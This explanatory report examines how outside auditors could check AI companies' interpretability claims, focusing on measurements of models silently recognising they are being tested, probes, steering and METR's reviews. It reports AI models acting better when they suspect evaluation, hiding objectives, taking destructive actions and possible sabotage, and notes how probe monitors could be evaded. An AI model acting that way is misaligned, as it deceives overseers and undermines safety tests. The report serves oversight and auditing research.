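# How outside auditors could check AI companies' interpretability claims without full public disclosure

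## What interpretability claims are and why outsiders cannot easily check them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, usually publish a safety report when they release a new model. Much of the evidence in these reports is behavioural, meaning that staff give the model tasks and grade its answers. Some evidence now comes from interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs.

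An interpretability claim is a statement about a model that rests on measurements of its internal workings, not only on its outputs. For example, in the system card for its model Mythos 5 (the technical report that accompanies the release), Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Anthropic also reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware, while it acts, that these actions are transgressive. An outsider with a transcript can see a reckless action, but the evidence of awareness comes from internal measurements on Anthropic's computers, so a reader of the card has to trust the company's account of them.

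Developers increasingly need such readings. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives Anthropic's reasons. People who monitor a model mostly read its outputs and the reasoning it writes down before answering, and this may catch fewer problems as models do more of their work without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. More of the evidence is therefore inside the model, where only the developer can examine it.

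### Weights, activations, probes and steering

A language model is a very long calculation that uses fixed numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and every question. A crude spam filter has weights too. It might give the word "lottery" three points, "invoice" one point and "grandmother" minus two. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model, just as anyone who copies this list of points can run the filter.

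Activations are the intermediate values that the calculation produces for a particular input. In the spam filter, they would be the running totals for one email, and a different email would give different totals from the same weights. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model's activations as long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. People cannot tell what these numbers mean just by looking at them.

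A probe is a simple classifier that turns such a list into an answer to one question. Think of a mechanic who has listened to a hundred engines, some with a worn bearing and some without, and can now pick out the worn ones by ear. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, give the standard recipe: take a set of labelled examples, choose one layer of the model (one stage of the calculation), and fit a logistic regression to that layer's activations. Write *a* for the list of activations on a prompt. The fitting procedure looks for a list *w* of the same length, and a number *b*, such that

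p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

comes out near 1 for prompts with the label "this is a test" and near 0 for the others. On a new prompt, *p* is the probe's reading.

Probes can go wrong in the same way as the mechanic. If all the engines with worn bearings were also old, the mechanic may have learned to recognize the sound of an old engine. Similarly, a probe for "this is a test" may respond to stilted wording that tests happen to have. Even a correct reading shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues urge caution about drawing conclusions from presence alone.

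Steering partly closes that gap by testing whether changing a model's activations changes its behaviour as an interpretation predicts. Researchers record average activations on prompts that involve a concept and on matched prompts that do not, then subtract the second average from the first to get a direction *v*. While the model runs, they replace its activations *a* with *a* + α*v*, where a positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. If behaviour shifts as predicted, that supports the interpretation. Any disturbance might change behaviour somewhat, so Anthropic also steers with unrelated directions as a control.

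### Three kinds of claim

The simplest kind of interpretability claim is a finding about one model. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes represented that it was being tested without writing this in its output. To check this finding, an outsider needs the exact version of the model that Anthropic studied, the prompts and the measuring tool. Anthropic states in the Mythos Preview card that it ran its internal analyses on various early versions, whose behaviour may not fully represent the final one.

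Other claims concern a method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a sentence in plain English, the other turns the sentence back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. The training does not directly reward sentences for accurately describing what the model computed, as the researchers acknowledge, but they report that the explanations became more informative during training in three Claude models. Outsiders can test much of this because the team released its training code and trained versions of the tool for popular open models, whose weights anyone can download. Only Anthropic can measure whether the tool works equally well on Claude.

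The most demanding claim is that an internal monitor already in use catches what it should. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which in total adds about 1% to computation. The important number is how many harmful exchanges the probe misses. These don't appear in the log of alarms, so somebody has to search a sample of the unflagged traffic, or stage attacks and count the misses. The result also becomes outdated, because attackers change their phrasing and, when the developer retrains the model, the old *w* may no longer fit the new activations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

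Errors in one of these claims carry over to the claims that depend on it. If the sentence-writing tool invents details, those details end up in the findings based on it and affect any monitor built on those findings.

### The conflict of interest in self-assessment

At present, the developer usually checks its own interpretability claims. The problem with this is easiest to see in how a measurement comes to be reported.

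For Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored the model's activations during training. Staff listed concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and matched each to features, which are patterns of activation that a separate tool had isolated. They sampled training transcripts and flagged those where a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. A pipeline built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. Staff discarded clusters where the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model writing fiction about a deceiver, then reviewed the most concerning of the rest by hand. The card includes a few examples "out of many more".

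Anthropic chose the concepts, the threshold, the meaning of "uninteresting" and the examples, and an outsider sees only what was left. These choices are sensible, and any such search would probably need similar ones, but a worrying pattern could be lost at any stage without anyone deliberately hiding it.

The decision about when to stop looking can skew results more subtly. After an alarming result, a team will check for bugs, try another layer and rewrite the prompts, but it may stop after a reassuring one. Suppose researchers try twenty independent versions of a measurement, each with a 5% chance of looking reassuring by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A report that includes only that result can be accurate but still mislead readers by omitting the other nineteen. The same company then decides what to redact.

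A model's release may depend on an interpretability reading. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of safety measures that hurt the company commercially, including the delay of Mythos. By then Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document a US company submits before it sells shares to the public. Amodei's list is evidence both that a developer sometimes acts against its commercial interest and that a bad reading can cost it a lot of money.

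In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call the conflict of interest structural because a company judges whether its own system is too risky to release while also pursuing capability, speed and market position. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early, which matters even if no one lies. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) suggests that internal auditors may be lenient because they do not want colleagues to see them as slowing things down. Apollo had a stake in this argument because it was setting itself up as an external auditor, but the pressure it describes is familiar from other workplaces.

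The people with enough access to assess the risk have a conflict of interest. Giving the job to outsiders without that conflict is difficult because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, they often lack the access they would need.

### Why developers keep the evidence secret

One remedy would be to publish everything: weights, probes, test prompts, logs. Developers of closed models refuse, and they have some good reasons.

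Theft of the weights is the most serious risk. Someone who steals them can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further. Auditors use fine-tuning to find harmful abilities that a model doesn't normally show, and a thief could use it to bring out those abilities. The company cannot take the weights back once they are out. Details of architecture and training are ordinary trade secrets. Evidence about a monitor in use consists partly of real people's conversations, which the developer should not publish.

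Publication can also weaken safeguards. An attacker who has a probe's *w* can search for a wording of a harmful request that keeps *p* low. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how they think people might use a model to build chemical or biological weapons. Once a test scenario is on the web, it can also enter the next model's training data, and that model may then recognise it. This would ruin a measurement of whether the model notices that it is being tested.

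Companies can use these reasons to withhold embarrassing material as easily as dangerous material, and a reader looking at a redacted paragraph cannot tell which it held. But there are options between publishing everything and trusting the company. Companies routinely show sensitive records, under controlled terms, to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. With financial audits, the public gets a conclusion from somebody who saw the records. Even with full publication, the public would still need such a person, since much of the material takes an expert to interpret.

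### Grades of access

The access a developer gives an expert limits what the expert can conclude. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and adds two of its own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Grade | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Behaviour on test questions and under hand-written attacks; whether the model writes that it is being tested |
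| Grey-box | Some internals, such as output probabilities or a selection of activations | Stronger attacks guided by those values; perhaps a repeat of one probe reading, if the right activations are on offer |
| De facto white-box | Freedom to run any computation on the model, but not to copy the weights | Probes, steering and fine-tuning of the auditor's own design |
| White-box | Full activations, weights and architecture | The same tests, on the auditor's own machines |
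| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, internal test results, staff | How the developer trained the model; whether it reported everything it measured |

For an interpretability claim, the bottom row matters as much as the rows above it, because an auditor with full white-box access could reproduce a published probe reading exactly and still not learn about nineteen unpublished ones.

Brundage and colleagues give a longer and more current list, ranging from sampling interfaces to board minutes, approval emails and informal conversations with employees. It includes what an auditor of interpretability evidence would ask for first: model internals, earlier saved versions of the model, and the prompts, scoring rules and logs behind internal tests. Their definitions differ a little from the older ones. For example, they count a model's written reasoning as grey-box access and training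 data as white-box. An audit described as having "white-box access" therefore needs a description of what the auditor actually saw, which Casper and colleagues also ask for. Without that description, an audit can produce the false confidence that Apollo Research warned about in 2023.

When Google lobbied the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's argument has some force for claims about performance, but very little for claims that something inside the model does not appear in its output.

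*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to conceal an objective and had several teams try to find it. The team with only ordinary API access, which let it send prompts and read replies, failed. In a later comparison of eight techniques, analyzing the training data and analyzing the model's internal features were the most effective. One team's failure is weak evidence, and the researchers also found promising black-box methods, such as getting the model to adopt another persona that shares its knowledge but not its inclination to keep the secret.

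Outside evaluators nonetheless work mostly near the top of the table. *Position* (2026) describes pre-release evaluation as usually voluntary, with behavioural and only occasionally grey-box access. It calls a safety claim "fragile" when no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may well be true, but outsiders cannot determine whether it is.

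Three kinds of institution could make these claims easier for outsiders to check. Accredited auditors are private organisations that an outside body has approved to examine a developer and publish a judgement. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for them, along with an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke the approval. Under a confidential access regime, the developer admits selected outsiders, or runs their tests in a sealed computing environment, while the underlying material stays secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes such a plan, which would embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Under regulator inspection, officials with statutory powers can examine a developer without its consent.

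## Checking one claim: whether a model silently knows it is being tested

A safety test is useful only if the model would behave in much the same way outside it. Some models recognise tests and write as much in their reasoning, so developers count how often this happens, but the count can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's comparison of two successive Claude models. When AISI asked the models after a conversation whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models raised the possibility without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who saw only the second result would think the newer model noticed tests less often.

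Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it is "unverbalized" when the model does not write it down. This awareness can change the model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's model o3. When researchers deleted remarks about evaluation from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Other models may be less sensitive. Donnelly and colleagues cite work on open-weight reasoning models in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers.

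### Where the 6.5% comes from

Apollo Research quotes Anthropic as finding 6.5% unverbalized awareness of being tested in Mythos Preview, against 0.8% verbalized. The measurement began with automated audits, in which software puts the model through staged scenarios. In one, Mythos Preview plays a shopping assistant for a darknet market, and a user asks it to buy weapons-grade uranium. Another language model removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation, because awareness would be unsurprising there. A grader then checked each of the model's turns for remarks about being in a test.

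To look for awareness that the model didn't state, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, the half of its sentence-writing tool that turns an activation into English. Anthropic applied it to the activation at the colon that opens the model's turn, where the model often stores information about its upcoming reply. A grader then checked the resulting sentences for signs that the model was aware of being tested. In the uranium scenario, the model refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation as though the stakes were real, while the verbalizer produced the phrase "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

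Anthropic reports that 83.0% of turns showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness in some form. The 6.5% and 0.8% add up to only 7.3%, which leaves 0.3 points unaccounted for. These are probably turns in which the model wrote that it was in a test and the verbalizer also detected this. If so, the full verbalized rate is about 1.1%. An auditor with the underlying counts could quickly settle this.

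The choice of unit makes a much bigger difference. The 6.5% is a share of turns, and a conversation has many turns. Among conversations, 71.3% showed no unverbalized awareness, so almost 29% showed some. A majority of investigations, which can each contain several conversations, also showed some, although Anthropic notes that some investigations ended with a "debrief" that discussed evaluation openly. All three counts accurately describe the same data. Counting all the ambiguous turns as aware would also raise the total from 7.6% to 17.0%.

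As a control, Anthropic ran the same measurement on 465 transcripts of its own staff using Claude for programming. Only seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed unverbalized awareness. That is reassuring, but debugging code is very different from refusing to buy uranium, and Anthropic acknowledges that spurious readings could be more common in real high-stakes conversations.

Anthropic also built a probe as a second check, but the percentages do not come from it. The probe was made by contrasting prompts that called a situation a test with matched prompts that did not. It was "somewhat noisy" and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Anthropic had more confidence in the transcripts that both tools flagged, and the card's four worked examples all come from that group. The weak agreement overall is a reason to doubt at least one of the tools, and their agreement on a few chosen transcripts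 does not show which one.

### What steering added

Anthropic also tested whether suppressing the model's representation of being tested changed its behaviour, as it had earlier for Opus 4.6. It built three directions from paired prompts, one each for recognising a test, having one's outputs monitored, and acting differently when observed. During the audits, it suppressed each direction about as strongly as it could before the model's output began to degenerate. One of its several control directions was the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

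Suppressing the awareness directions made Mythos Preview mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more, mainly by cooperating with human misuse. The effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with its previous models.

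This suggests that the ordinary audits make the model look somewhat better than it is. The steering result does little to confirm the 6.5% figure, because Anthropic ran the steering on an early version of the model, with a slightly different set of scenarios, and used directions rather than the sentences behind the 6.5% figure.

### The later figure of 16%

In May 2026 Anthropic published more results from the complete sentence-writing tool, the natural language autoencoder. In a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while programming, the tool's explanations showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and under 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

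The 6.5% and 16% figures can't be compared. The 16% is for Opus 4.6, an older model, and is a share of transcripts, while the 6.5% is a share of turns. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random points from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the explanation at any of those points mentioned a test. This rule makes false alarms more likely. If the tool wrongly mentioned a test at one point in a thousand, independently each time, it would flag 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%, of transcripts in which the model did not suspect a test.

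The researchers checked for false alarms. The tool flagged two of 50 programming transcripts from real use, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They treated this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor, and 10 of their 16 evaluations had rates above 5%. But with only two flagged transcripts in a sample of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

Steering the model towards awareness of being tested raised the tool's readings, and steering it away lowered them. Rewriting test questions to sound like ordinary requests lowered the readings or left them unchanged in all eleven evaluations. This is good evidence that the tool responds to something related to testing. However, a tool that only recognised what exam questions look like would also give higher readings on benchmarks than on real traffic, and lower readings after the rewriting.

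Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their measure is not calibrated, that the 50-point rule is arbitrary, and that the results are best for comparing one condition with another. The measure can also miss cases. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, it showed less awareness of being tested than the model had openly written down.

### What an auditor would have to do

An auditor who wanted to check the Mythos Preview claim would need to take seven steps, and they call for different kinds of access.

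1. Confirm which model is under examination. The auditor computes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes, and compares it with the hash of the version that customers use. This takes de facto white-box access, or a signed report from a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment.
2. Recompute the published result from the same transcripts, with the same verbalizer, filters and grading instructions. This takes activations together with outside-the-box access to the test materials.
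3. Measure how often the tool raises a false alarm and how often it misses a real case. This takes examples with known answers, so the auditor usually needs fine-tuning access to create them.
4. Compare the probe, or the steering direction, with many random directions. Reading a probe takes activations, and random steering takes the ability to change them.
5. Repeat the measurement on prompts that the auditor chose and the developer has not seen. Grey-box access may be enough if the developer returns the right activations.
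6. Steer the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This takes de facto white-box access, or an interface through which the auditor can apply steering directions.
7. Ask which analyses the developer ran and left out. This takes outside-the-box access to experiment logs, earlier drafts and staff, the sort of unpublished material that the evaluation organisation METR has read at Anthropic's invitation.

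Recomputing a result is more than a formality, because small differences in setup can change the outcome. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a toy experiment in which Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. The result depended on small details of the prompt and of how they sampled replies, and it appeared not to replicate on the interface Anthropic sells to the public. An outsider who tried only that interface might have concluded that Anthropic was wrong, when the conditions were different.

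Logs matter for similar reasons. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probes on six models, normally read at the last token of the prompt. For one model, Nemotron3-49B, the probe was near chance at most layers when read there, so the paper also reports an average over all the tokens. If the paper had not disclosed this change, readers would not know that the usual method had mostly failed on that model.

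### How false alarms change the answer

The third step can change the conclusion completely. Suppose a probe flags 6.5% of transcripts. Suppose also that it catches 80% of the transcripts in which the model has recognised a test, and wrongly flags 5% of those in which it has not. These error rates are invented. Write *f* for the share of transcripts flagged, *s* for the share of true cases caught, *q* for the false-positive rate and *t* for the true rate of awareness. The flags come partly from true cases and partly from false alarms, so

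f = s·t + q·(1 − t), which gives t = (f − q) / (s − q).

With these numbers, t = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%. Of 1,000 transcripts, 20 would be true cases, and the probe would catch 16 of them. It would also flag 49 of the other 980, so about three quarters of its 65 flags would be false.

If the false-positive rate were 1%, also an invented figure, and the other numbers stayed the same, t would be (0.065 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 7%, and most of the alarms would be real. If the false-positive rate were 6.5%, the same published figure would be compatible with no awareness.

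Anthropic's programming control gives some idea of *q*. If the 0.3% applied to the staged scenarios too, and the tool caught 80% of true cases (an invented figure), the true rate would be about 7.8%. But auditors can't assume that the 0.3% applies, because a false-positive rate depends on the prompts as well as the tool, and the dramatic scenarios that fill a safety audit are the most likely to set off false alarms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found 97% agreement between their grader and two people on 186 explanations. That helps little here, because it shows only that the grader could tell whether a sentence from the tool mentioned a test, and the sentence could still be false of the model.

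### Models with known answers

Measuring *s* and *q* requires cases where the right answer is known. People cannot look inside Mythos Preview and see what it believes, so researchers train other models to have a property and test whether their tools can find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the experiment with the concealed objective. They invented an academic paper about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Some of the biases were harmless, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, and others were harmful, such as scoring answers lower if they advise people to see a doctor. They put documents about the paper into the model's training data, then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases while hiding that it was doing so. The model's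 underlying goal was to get high scores from the reward model.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included interpretability, attempts to trip the model up, and searches of the data. The fourth team had only API access and failed. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, it is unclear from the contest how much access to the weights alone contributed.

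Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two by having AI agents with different sets of tools search for the same planted goal in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Without the training data, agents that could use the sentence-writing tool found the goal 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. The choice of layer also made a large difference. A version of the tool trained just before the middle of the model produced explanations that mentioned reward-model bias. A version trained two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not reward-model bias.

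Planting a hidden goal in a model lets researchers measure how often a search finds it, and therefore how much a failed search should lower suspicion. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden goal, and a search would find such a goal 15% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the suspicion should fall only to about 8.6%. At that catch rate, a report that "our audit found no hidden goal" means very little. Without a planted goal, nobody would know the catch rate, and the report might sound reassuring. Natural goals may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

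Donnelly and colleagues applied the same idea to evaluation awareness. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models. In the documents, these models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training stopped Qwen from discussing this in its reasoning. The researchers could then use the sign as a label for each answer and compare it with readings from inside the model. When they told the model that it was not in an evaluation, the share of answers with the sign fell below 1% on every set of questions they tested this way.

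They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen answer with the sign than to one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Across four sets of prompts, the best of ten probes had a median of 0.66. Probes built from contrasting prompts, including one that followed Anthropic's recipe, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. The Jacobian Lens, a method that translates activations into likely words, reached 0.72 at its best, and a question-answering tool called an Activation Oracle reached 0.63.

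One probe scored 0.93 on a single set of questions. But every prompt in that set began with one of two words, and the opening word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97. An auditor who saw only the 0.93 score would have thought the probe was excellent.

These are poor results for probes, and they fit Anthropic's description of its own probe as noisy. They do not show whether the 6.5% figure is right, because Donnelly and colleagues did not test an activation verbalizer like Anthropic's. Their model also reacts mostly to questions that look like exams. It added the sign to 99.7% of answers on a standard multiple-choice test, but to only 0.2% on a set of staged scenarios about misaligned agents, which are closer to Anthropic's audits. A label that tracks whether a model notices an exam may not reliably show whether it notices a staged crime. Still, if a method fails in an easy setting,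 there should be separate evidence that it works in a harder one before anyone relies on it there.

The evidence from cases with known answers is more encouraging for steering. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints (annotations) to its Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. A steering direction suppressed the type hints, and the model behaved during evaluations as it would in ordinary use.

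### When better controls weaken a result

Probes for evaluation awareness have often been trained to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chats, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested which of these differences a probe detects, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. She had another model rewrite ordinary user requests as benchmark questions, for example with four options labelled A to D, while keeping their ordinary purpose. A standard probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations, but no requests of the same kind in their original, casual form.

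Length could not explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the training prompts. Tone could not explain it either, because rewriting the requests in formal academic language without the benchmark layout had almost no effect. When she retrained the probe on data that mixed layouts and purposes, it wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the disguised requests. The original probe's false-positive rate (*q* in the invented example) was zero on one set of prompts and 94.5% on another, so quoting a single rate would be meaningless.

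Her repair may look better than it is. The casual evaluation prompts came from a single collection of dialogues that appeared in both the training and the test data, so the retrained probe may partly have learned to recognise that collection. The original problem may also be smaller in large models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that bigger models respond less to layout and more to the situation. Anthropic built its probe for Mythos Preview by comparing the same situation with and without a statement that it was a test, which avoids the layout problem. However, the probe could have learned to detect explicit talk of testing, which is absent when a model keeps its suspicion to itself.

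Steering experiments have also had problems with controls. AISI researchers repeated Anthropic's steering method on the open model GLM-5, using the blackmail scenario. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that a direction built from sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a direction built to suppress evaluation awareness. The article is an AI-generated news summary and deserves some caution. The researchers reportedly still thought Anthropic's experiments had probably found something real, but wanted more work before anyone relied on them for safety claims.

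*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) provides a smaller example from outside safety research. The researchers steered the open model OLMo to change how often one type of event appeared in its output. Steering along a random direction lowered the rate by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at double that strength. The intended direction had much larger effects, so the main result held, but the researchers acknowledge that a single random direction is a limited control.

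The auditor therefore needs many random directions. If the awareness direction were no more special than the random ones, it would still have the largest effect by chance one time in five with four random directions, and one time in twenty with nineteen. Anthropic used "several" random directions for Mythos Preview, and they had modest or statistically insignificant effects on the model's behaviour. The auditor would want to know how many there were, who chose them, and whether anyone had tried others.

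### How far Anthropic relies on its own tools

Anthropic says its staff read these explanations for general themes and try to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. In the priorities update of December 2026, Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the interpretability team is turning to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating activations into text is one of the more successful lines of research, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

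If a developer acknowledges that a tool can only support other evidence, an auditor should ask what that evidence is and whether it would justify releasing the model without the tool's readings.

The measurement methods also keep changing. For Mythos 5, released after Mythos Preview, Anthropic again reported significant awareness of being tested that the model did not always verbalize, and introduced new and more detailed measurements. A result from a new method can't show whether awareness rose or fell between models. An auditor would need to run the old method on the new model, or the new method on the old one, and only the developer has both models and both methods.

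### Equal access for outside evaluators

In May 2026 Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, proposed a general rule they call access parity. If a developer's internal evaluators used some form of access to a model, its external evaluators should get functionally equivalent access. The developer could refuse only by showing that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative would allow equally good tests.

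The proposal also sets a minimum level of access that does not depend on what the internal team did. External evaluators would get the model's raw written reasoning, its activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with some safeguards removed. If the developer steers its model to suppress evaluation awareness, the evaluators would get an interface that lets them do the same. For the Mythos Preview claim, this would give an auditor access to most of the seven steps. The auditor could plant known answers, use new prompts and try a hundred random directions.

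It would not open up all of them. Equivalent access to the model does not include the record of what the internal team tried and dropped, so a selective report could still pass. Beyond the minimum, parity also depends on what the developer chose to do. A company whose staff never trained an activation verbalizer would not have to provide one to outsiders, and a company that wanted to limit outsiders' access would have a small reason to do less interpretability work.

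Apollo Research also argues that activations are harder to disguise through training than written outputs are, though it again has a stake, since it would be among the organisations to gain access. The argument may be true, but the results from Donnelly and colleagues show that a signal can be present in principle even when current tools can't read it. Outsiders with full access to activations might still be unable to say how often a model silently recognises a test, but they could at least say how large the error was, which nobody outside the company can do now.

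Cost is a reasonable objection, but it depends heavily on the step. Repeating the published measurement is cheap. The verbalizer reads one activation per turn and writes about 500 tokens about it, so 2,700 turns would take roughly 1.4 million tokens. Building an independent verbalizer is much more expensive. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a preparatory stage and then a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for the main stage of training. Frontier models are far larger. An auditor who borrows the developer's verbalizer avoids that expense, but any mistakes the verbalizer makes will affect the audit. A sensible compromise might be to borrow the verbalizer and spend the savings on measuring its error rates.

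Security is a harder problem. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can also train away its refusals, so each outsider with this access adds login credentials that an attacker could steal. An attacker could also use steering interfaces to suppress whatever makes the model refuse. Apollo Research and AVERI respond briefly that evaluators could work in protected, isolated environments, though researchers still have to settle the technical details.

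## Invited reviewers: METR's reading of Anthropic's unpublished evidence

Apollo Research and AVERI propose much more access than outside evaluators usually get. Anthropic has already tried a more modest arrangement. It writes out its argument that a model is safe and lets an outside reviewer read the full version, including passages the public will not see. The reviewer then publishes an opinion. So far the reviewer has been the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

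### What Anthropic shared

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first report of this kind and covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It describes itself as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's safety framework, the company's published rules for handling severe risks. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison its successors' training data. The report concludes that the risk is very low but not fully negligible.

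METR began its review on 20 August 2025, about two months before Anthropic published the report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team received the full draft, a second copy with the planned redactions, and sample data from Anthropic's earlier alignment tests. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4.

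Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted draft from its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, which was reviewing the same report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote this internal review, which Bowman and colleagues released with their own report and METR's. Internal reviewers have a conflict of interest, but showing an outsider their unredacted draft helps a little, because the outsider can tell whether the company ignored or cut its own staff's objections.

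Early in the process, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of things it wanted to assume but could not verify. For instance, it asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had observed the model deliberately underperforming on a test, and that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning. METR asked that Anthropic's employees be able to read the company's answers, then asked to interview employees who had not yet read them, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had managed only one interview, which is a very small check, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

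The written questions were more productive. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its reasoning while still having them. Anthropic's staff had misunderstood one another about how the training worked, and the company does not seem to have been hiding anything.

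The second review, of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, took about a month in early 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again describes an unredacted report and a draft from the stress-testing team, along with Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It mentions no checklist or staff interviews.

### What METR disputed and what changed

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion both times. Its disagreements were about how well the evidence supported that conclusion.

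In 2025 Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad goal might not be a complex task. During training, a model could learn to keep quiet about such a goal without ever reasoning about it in writing. It could also learn to recognise tests without reasoning about them in writing, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less informative than the company believed. Anthropic later tried to measure this unspoken test awareness in Mythos Preview.

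METR was also unimpressed by some of the evidence that Anthropic's audits work, including the hidden-goal experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. METR thought the planted behaviour was so broad, common and surprising that catching it was not much of an achievement, especially for auditors with access to the training data. The result was therefore little evidence that audits would catch subtler or rarer problems.

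An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of those 12 are new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

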